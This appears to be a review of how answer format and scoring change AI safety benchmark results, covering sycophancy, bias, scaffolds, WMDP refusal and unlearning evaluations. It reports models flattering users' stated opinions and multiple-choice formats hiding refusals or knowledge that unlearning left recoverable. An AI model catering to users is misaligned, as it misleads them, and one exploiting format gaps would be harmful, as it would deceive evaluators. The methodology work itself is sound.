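| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Higher scores are better on every test. Removing the options raised measured safety on the first three tests but lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, where all five models lost 7 to 11 points. This is what one would expect if options help a model find or check an answer. But three of the MMLU questions referred to options that had been removed. Excluding those questions reduced the gap between formats from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models replied directly.

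On the bias test, the five models scored between 90.0% and 96.7% with options and between 97.5% and 100% without them, so the open-ended version could hardly distinguish between the models. On the 28 questions with a clear answer, accuracy rose from 91.1% with options to 99.3% without, which is more than the average gain. This suggests that the models did not improve simply by hedging on the many BBQ questions whose right answer is that nobody can tell.

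The sycophancy gap varied greatly between models. The sycophancy questions ask for an opinion after the user has expressed one, and the score is the share of answers that don't cater to the user.

| Model | With options | Without options | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
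| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |

The least sycophantic model is GPT-5.2 with answer options and Opus without them, by 15 points in each case. DeepSeek and Mistral also swap ranks between the two formats, while Llama ranks last in both.

### Two formats, two scorers

Gringras warns against concluding that Opus is less sycophantic when it writes freely, because the two formats were also scored differently. A program extracted the chosen option from each multiple-choice answer and compared it with a key. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the free-form replies using separate instructions for each test.

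Suppose, for example, that a model sides with the user on 40% of opinion questions and against the user on 20%, and would rather discuss both views on the remaining 40%. If it has to choose an option, it might split that remaining 40% evenly, so 40% of its answers would go against the user and its non-sycophancy score would be 40%. In free text it can discuss both views, and if the judge counts that as non-sycophantic, the score is 60%. The model's views are the same in both formats, but its score is 20 points higher in free text, which is about the size of the average gap in the experiment.

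A small follow-up on the bias questions suggests that being free not to choose affects the safety ratings. Gringras told GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek to name a person on ten of the questions, and the judge rated 12 of the 20 replies as safe, compared with all 20 of their ordinary free-form replies to the same questions. However, Gringras had selected these questions using the earlier multiple-choice results, and some replies still avoided naming anyone.

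Several checks make it less likely that the judge was simply lenient. Scores on MMLU fell when the options were removed, and scores on facts about AI hardly changed. But there were only ten questions about AI, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in those scores runs from −16 to +15 points. A language model that reviewed 30 of the free-form bias replies found no lenient ratings. Sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies were almost the same length on average, so the judge probably wasn't just rewarding longer replies. None of these checks tests the sycophancy ratings directly, and Gringras suggests having people score the replies again without seeing the original ratings.

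Two judges in Gringras's main experiment agreed on about 95% of ratings when they only had to decide whether a model had refused a request, but judges can disagree much more on harder questions. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined a test of requests that may be safe or unsafe depending on an accompanying image. As judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77% of the free-form answers, below the study's prediction of at least 85%. The study also compared free-form labels with labels based on how the tested models scored prewritten answers. The two sets of labels matched on only 60% of scenes for one model and 44% for the other.

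A better comparison would use the same scoring categories in both formats. The multiple-choice version could include an option to take no side, and a judge could decide which option each free-form reply supports. Researchers could then report the neutral answers separately. If Opus still sided with the user much less often in free-form replies, the difference would more likely come from the format than from the scoring.

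### When software removes the options

The 220 questions were a follow-up to a larger experiment on scaffolds, software that calls a model several times to complete a task. Gringras gave six models four safety tests, three of them multiple choice, and scored 60,112 responses. Two scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than a point, while a third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

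Map-reduce splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately, and then combines the answers. The smaller questions almost never included the original answer options. A developer could therefore give an agent a multiple-choice test without realising that the model mostly worked without seeing the options.

Gringras then added the options to every smaller question, with a note telling the model to consider them. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus gave 189 safe answers without a scaffold, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce when the options were restored. Restoring them recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models, but none of it in Llama 4. Some of the recovery may have come from the note rather than the options.

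TruthfulQA scores were 5.7 points higher in the open-ended version, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points. Map-reduce differs from open-ended answering because its final step still has to choose an option, using answers that the model wrote without seeing the options.

With map-reduce, the average sycophancy score changed by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Opus became 16.8 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 became 18.8 points less sycophantic.

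### Surveys of values and opinions

Researchers also use multiple-choice questionnaires to measure models' values, and they disagree about whether the format distorts the results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes three conflicting findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers became close to random after they corrected for biases towards particular letters and positions. Kabir and colleagues found that models' cultural leanings became stronger when they could answer freely. Moore and colleagues found relatively consistent answers in both formats.

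These studies used different questions and measures, so more than one could be right. A model with a strong leaning on a subject might show it in any format, while a model without one might choose options almost at random and give a balanced answer in free text. In a spot check for another test of cultural values, five of six free-form answers from GPT-4 were balanced, so a two-option question would have produced a preference missing from those written answers.

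The strongest evidence of a mismatch comes from the STONIC study, which compared each model's questionnaire answers with its free-text responses to concrete situations. Didenko and colleagues report a median rank correlation of only 0.04. This could mean that the formats measure different things, but unreliable measurements would also lower the correlation.

Didenko and colleagues used only two-option questions. Their ranking of 20 models stayed fairly stable when they changed the topic or the role the model played, even though individual scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. This stability makes the ranking more trustworthy for two-option questions, but doesn't show that it would hold in free text.

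### Refusing and not knowing

Some safety tests measure dangerous knowledge rather than values or behaviour. The best-known is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A high score shows that a model has knowledge that could help someone cause harm, but not whether the model would provide it.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on these questions with and without lettered options. Llama often refused the questions without options, and Qwen refused them less often. Both models almost never refused when given options, even on questions they usually refused without them.

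How often a model refused a question in free text was also unrelated to whether it chose the right letter. The models did about as well on questions they usually refused as on those they never refused, so ignorance can't explain the refusals. Multiple-choice scores alone therefore don't show which questions the models refused.

Here too, the formats had different scoring rules. For lettered questions, Epifantsev and colleagues counted a refusal whenever the most probable next token wasn't one of the four letters. For open-ended questions, they searched several replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Gringras found that such keyword searches can be unreliable. Using one would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The search could have miscounted some refusals here, but miscounting is unlikely to explain the difference between refusing often and almost never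 refusing.

### Has the model forgotten?

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests with multiple-choice questions. Researchers usually call it successful if the model no longer chooses the right answer letters on those questions but still does well on ordinary ones.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark first posted in October 2025, compares 12 unlearning methods on the same Llama model. Fan and colleagues scored each method by the letter the model chose on multiple-choice questions and by whether its written answers implied the correct answer. The table gives the results for written answers for three families of methods.

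| Type of method | Number of methods | Written answers that imply the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% |
| Push the model's predictions away from the original ones | 5 | 0–3% |
| Disrupt the model's internal representations | 4 | 0–21% |
| Train the model to decline or say it doesn't know | 3 | 7–38% |

Two widely used methods, NPO from the first family and RMU from the second, did about equally well when models answered multiple-choice questions by letter. But when models wrote out their answers, 16% of answers after RMU still implied the correct answer, compared with 2% after NPO. On these figures, NPO looks clearly better at removing knowledge.

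NPO's written answers, however, could be meaningless strings of characters. The method also lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similar levels, so the model's wrong choices came from general damage rather than a precise change to what it knew. The NPO model did about as well as the RMU model on general multiple-choice tests, but much worse when it had to follow written instructions or solve mathematics problems in its own words. A developer who used only multiple-choice tests could have missed that the model had partly lost the ability to write.

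The third family's methods, by contrast, looked worst on multiple-choice questions, probably because a model trained to decline questions can still choose an option, much like the models that Epifantsev and colleagues tested. Their results in free text varied widely. One method, DPO, kept the model's ability to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems close to the original level.

Fan and colleagues repeated the free-text scoring with a larger classifier and with a language model as the judge. The percentages changed somewhat, but the main differences between methods remained, so the scores seem reasonably reliable as a measure of whether the right answer appears. A low score could still mean either that the model has forgotten one subject or that it can no longer write, so researchers also need to test its writing on other subjects.

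The scoring rule can change which unlearning method looks better, even when the questions stay the same. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the right answers could still be obtained from models treated with RMU and NPO. They compared these models with the original model under three scoring rules.

| What counts as success | Result for RMU | Result for NPO |
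|---|---|---|
| The right letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly lower than the original | Slightly lower than the original |
| The right letter is more probable than any other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes the right answer | Lower in two of three subjects | Mostly higher than the original |

The first two rules use the same letter but can give very different results. A model fails the second rule if it starts its reply with anything other than the right letter, even if it still ranks that letter above the other three. The same first-token mismatch occurs with ordinary exam questions, but here someone could mistake it for forgetting.

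The third row seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, who found that an NPO model almost never wrote the right answer, but both results could be true if NPO makes an answer unlikely in normal use without removing it. Fan and colleagues measured what the model wrote in response to an ordinary question, whereas Feng and colleagues tested whether the answer could be obtained at all. The two studies also started from different original models.

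Feng and colleagues also scored the text of each option, without letters, after attempts to restore the knowledge. The models seemed to have regained most of what they had lost when scored by letter, but much less when scored by answer text, particularly after NPO. They warn that some of these attempts may teach the model new information, so a high score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge. They recommend reporting results for every format, because a model that can still give the information in one of them hasn't fully forgotten it.

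Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that a free-form test can also overstate how much a model has forgotten if it uses only a single deterministic answer per question.

### What each format can establish

Multiple-choice tests are best at showing that a model has dangerous knowledge. A model that scores 70% on four-option questions knows about 60% of the answers after allowing for lucky guesses, or fewer if the options give some answers away. But a model that can reliably pick the right answers could help someone who already has a list of possibilities, even if it wouldn't write the answers itself.

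A low multiple-choice score is weaker evidence of safety. The model may lack the knowledge, but it may also handle answer options badly, favour one letter or have been damaged by unlearning. For behaviours such as sycophancy, even a high score is little evidence of what the model would do when it can hedge, refuse or suggest something else.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
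| Chooses the right letters | The model has the knowledge, or the options contain clues | Whether it would tell a user |
| Chooses letters at random | It doesn't use the knowledge in this format | Whether the knowledge is gone |
| Refuses in free text | It refuses this request in this wording | Whether it has the knowledge, and how it responds to other wordings |
| Gives a harmful answer in free text | It can and sometimes will do so | How often this happens in ordinary use |

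A free-form test is closer to how people use a chatbot, so it is better evidence of what a model will do for them. But its results depend on how accurately the replies are judged, and a small test can't rule out rare failures. The percentages in *Fake Alignment* imply that there were 75 safety questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a safe open-ended reply to all of them. A model that gave harmful replies to 3.9% of such requests, or 39,000 in a million, would still have a 5% chance of passing all 75.

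Wang and colleagues propose counting a model as safe on a question only if it passes both versions. This is cautious, but the score then also depends on how well the model handles multiple-choice options. MOSS gave safe replies to 95% of the open-ended questions, yet its combined score could be at most 11%. That figure would greatly exaggerate the danger of a chatbot, but it might be more relevant for an agent that has to choose between actions.

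Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite score, which averages different safety tests into one number, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be nearly useless or fairly good for comparing models. Gringras therefore recommends testing each model in the configuration people will use.
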